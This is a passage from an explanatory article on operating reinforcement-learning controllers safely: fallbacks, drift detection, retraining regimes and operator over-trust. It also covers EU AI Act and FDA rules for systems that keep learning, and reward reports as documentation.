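| Wider control | The above, plus regular comparisons with the incumbent | The same, plus a drift alarm or the loss of the measured gain |

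A serious breach or a failed sensor should trigger the fallback controller automatically. The condition for returning to the learned policy should be stricter than the one for leaving it; otherwise, the two controllers may alternate every few minutes.

Running the incumbent system on occasional days keeps it working as a fallback and shows whether the learned policy still does better. If the policy saves 10 per cent, running the incumbent one day in 20 reduces the overall saving to 9.5 per cent.

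### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in equipment, sensors or people's behaviour that makes a policy less suitable. Operators can look for it in inputs, prediction errors, margins to safety limits and outcomes.

Inputs are the easiest to check because software can count how many readings fall outside the range of the training data. But an unusual reading may be harmless, and this check won't detect problems that leave the readings unchanged, such as unmeasured fouling.

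Prediction errors can reveal such fouling. A standard method, the cumulative sum, adds up small errors that point the same way:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the actual temperature minus the predicted one, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. An alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h.

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2°C and a mean of zero until fouling makes the room 0.3°C warmer than predicted on average. If k is 0.1°C and readings are taken every five minutes, the threshold has these effects.

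| Threshold h | Average time to detect the fouling | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | About half an hour | About 3 days |
| 2°C | Just under an hour | About 16 months |

Waiting an extra half hour removes nearly all the false alarms. In practice, errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. Engineers should therefore set the threshold using records of normal operation.

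A shrinking safety margin can be a warning sign before any limit is broken. If a room's daily peak rises from 25.5 to 26.5°C over a summer, it is still below a 27°C limit, but the margin has fallen from 1.5 to 0.5°C. More frequent interventions by the safety filter are a similar warning. These checks need an independent sensor, because a fault in a shared thermometer can cause errors in the policy, the filter and the monitor at the same time.

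Outcomes are the most important thing to monitor, but they can take too long to show harm. If a treatment policy started to raise mortality from 6 to 8 per cent at a hospital that treats 100 such patients a month, the hospital would need about 1,200 patients, or a year of data, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, even if it knew the old rate exactly. If the outcome is survival at 90 days, it would have to wait another three months, and by then the policy would have caused about 30 extra deaths.

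Hospitals would therefore also have to monitor earlier signs, such as blood pressure or unusual doses. These signs can mislead, since a drug may raise blood pressure without improving survival.

### Frozen, retrained or always learning?

A frozen policy stays the same until someone replaces it. It can respond to changes that show up in its inputs and were covered in training, such as ordinary weather, but it cannot learn that a pump has worn out. Engineers can test it thoroughly once and retest it when the equipment, sensors or goals change.

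Scheduled retraining adapts a system to slower changes that appear in recent records. The interval can be a day, as in the chiller project, or several weeks, as with DeepStock. Each new version needs its own tests, even if the code is unchanged. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign, and that small implementation choices can decide whether training succeeds. A sensible routine is to run the new version on a fixed set of difficult cases, repeat the safety checks, compare it with the current version in shadow mode, and keep the current version ready to restore.

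Continuous learning, as in Lyft's matcher, responds fastest but leaves little time to test each change before it affects a decision. Engineers have to test the updating method instead, limit how much it can change the policy, and save earlier versions so they can undo a bad update. They also need to turn off learning when a sensor fails, or the policy will adapt to the fault.

Teams can combine these approaches. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle of use and redesign in which analysts can study earlier data while the system keeps learning. The system makes small adjustments itself, and people decide whether to change its inputs, actions or reward.

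### Operators and other teams

Operators may override a policy because they know something its sensors do not measure, or because they distrust an unfamiliar decision. Recording the reason helps engineers tell these cases apart. A low override rate does not prove that the advice is good, because staff may have stopped checking it. Engineers can test for over-trust by including deliberately wrong advice in a simulator exercise and counting how often staff accept it.

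Automation can also weaken the skills the fallback depends on. If the policy runs the plant on ordinary days, operators get little practice and take over mainly during faults, when the work is hardest. Regular manual sessions, in a simulator if the live plant is too dangerous, would keep those skills in use.

A learning system can disrupt the work of teams that don't operate it. Sébastien Martin, who helped develop Lyft's matcher, explains in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) that it complicated other teams' experiments. A pricing team wants only prices to change during a test, but the matcher keeps changing by itself.

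For example, if Lyft raised fares in alternate periods, the matcher might learn higher driver values during the expensive periods and carry them into the normal ones. The pricing team's comparison would then reflect both the prices and the matching decisions. Lyft could avoid this by freezing the matcher during the test, but the result might not hold once learning resumed. It could also keep separate driver values for each price, but each set would learn from less data.

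Martin also says staff found it harder to improve the matcher when they no longer clearly understood what it was doing. A doctoral student was working with Lyft on that problem. The project took more than a year, which Martin calls very long for a technology company, and the team had to persuade colleagues to give up control over decisions central to their work.

### Failures and withdrawn systems

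Published failures include the poor matches from an early version of Lyft's matcher, the Oralytics outages and the advisory system that Google replaced.

None of these cases involved a reported injury, but they are a poor guide to how often learned controllers fail. Most come from accounts by the teams involved, and a company that switches off a disappointing controller has little reason to publish the result. Calculating an incident rate would also require the total hours in service, including at companies that publish nothing.

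### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. One high-risk category covers safety components used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

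The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An energy-saving controller in a heating network might therefore fall outside the definition if separate equipment keeps the network safe, but not if people's safety depends on the controller.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as an example of a high-risk system. AI that forecasts demand to optimise a power grid is not high-risk, provided other systems handle the core safety functions. By analogy, a European version of the I-24 controller would probably be high-risk, as would a policy that directly corrects grid frequency.

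Advisory systems are harder to classify. In its draft guidelines, the Commission counts a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not one that flags anomalies for an operator to check. The final guidelines may classify these tools differently. The Commission opened the draft for consultation on 19 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), before the amended definition became law.

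Providers of critical-infrastructure systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Official technical standards would make this easier, because the law presumes that a system that follows them meets the requirements they cover. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

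A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Without it, continuous learning could be impractical. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that time. The recital gives a new software architecture and a new intended purpose as examples of changes that need a new assessment.

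Daily retraining could therefore continue if the provider had defined the training method, the permitted range of behaviour and the tests for each version. Giving the policy control of new equipment would probably require another assessment, unless the original covered it. The exception would not cover a policy that could change in unspecified ways.

Systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include motorway controllers, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

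### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

A treatment policy that qualifies as a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The device assessment will then also cover the AI requirements. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it can limit those requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to simplify device law and also covers the AI Act's list of product laws, which determines how directly the Act applies to devices.

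In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets device manufacturers seek approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

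A plan for updating an insulin-dosing policy, for example, might allow monthly retraining as long as the inputs and maximum dose stay the same. It would set out the tests each new version must pass and assess the risk that it works less well for some patients. Adding a second drug would fall outside the plan.

A policy that changes after every patient is harder to fit into such a plan, because there is no time to validate each version. The manufacturer would probably have to validate the updating rule and strictly limit how far it could change the doses. Records of each version would also matter, since a hospital investigating an injury needs to know which one recommended the dose. The FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised the guidance in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

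### Reward reports

Change control plans cover modifications that a manufacturer can foresee. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that also tracks unexpected behaviour after deployment. A reward report records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, and what they expect to happen. They update the report as the system and its effects change.

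Gilbert and colleagues argue that existing documents, such as model cards, describe a model at one point in time. Issuing a new card after each update would still not record why the designers chose a learning method or what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. Users may also see the same interface while the model behind it changes.

At the ETA Research Factory, for example, engineers could use a reward report to record the penalty they set for each degree of temperature shortfall and how they expected the machines to run. When the policy left one heat and power unit permanently off, they would have to record whether this was an acceptable way to cut costs or a sign that the reward was wrong. They could then check whether a revised reward had the intended effect.

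*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents reward reports as a step towards certifying reinforcement learning systems for particular fields. It suggests linking them to existing government assessments and to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. Civil society groups could also use the reports to study effects on particular groups, such as drivers who get fewer long trips under a new matching system.

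That would require companies to publish more than they often do now. For instance, DiDi did not disclose the measures behind its citywide improvement, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it went to drivers, passengers or the company.
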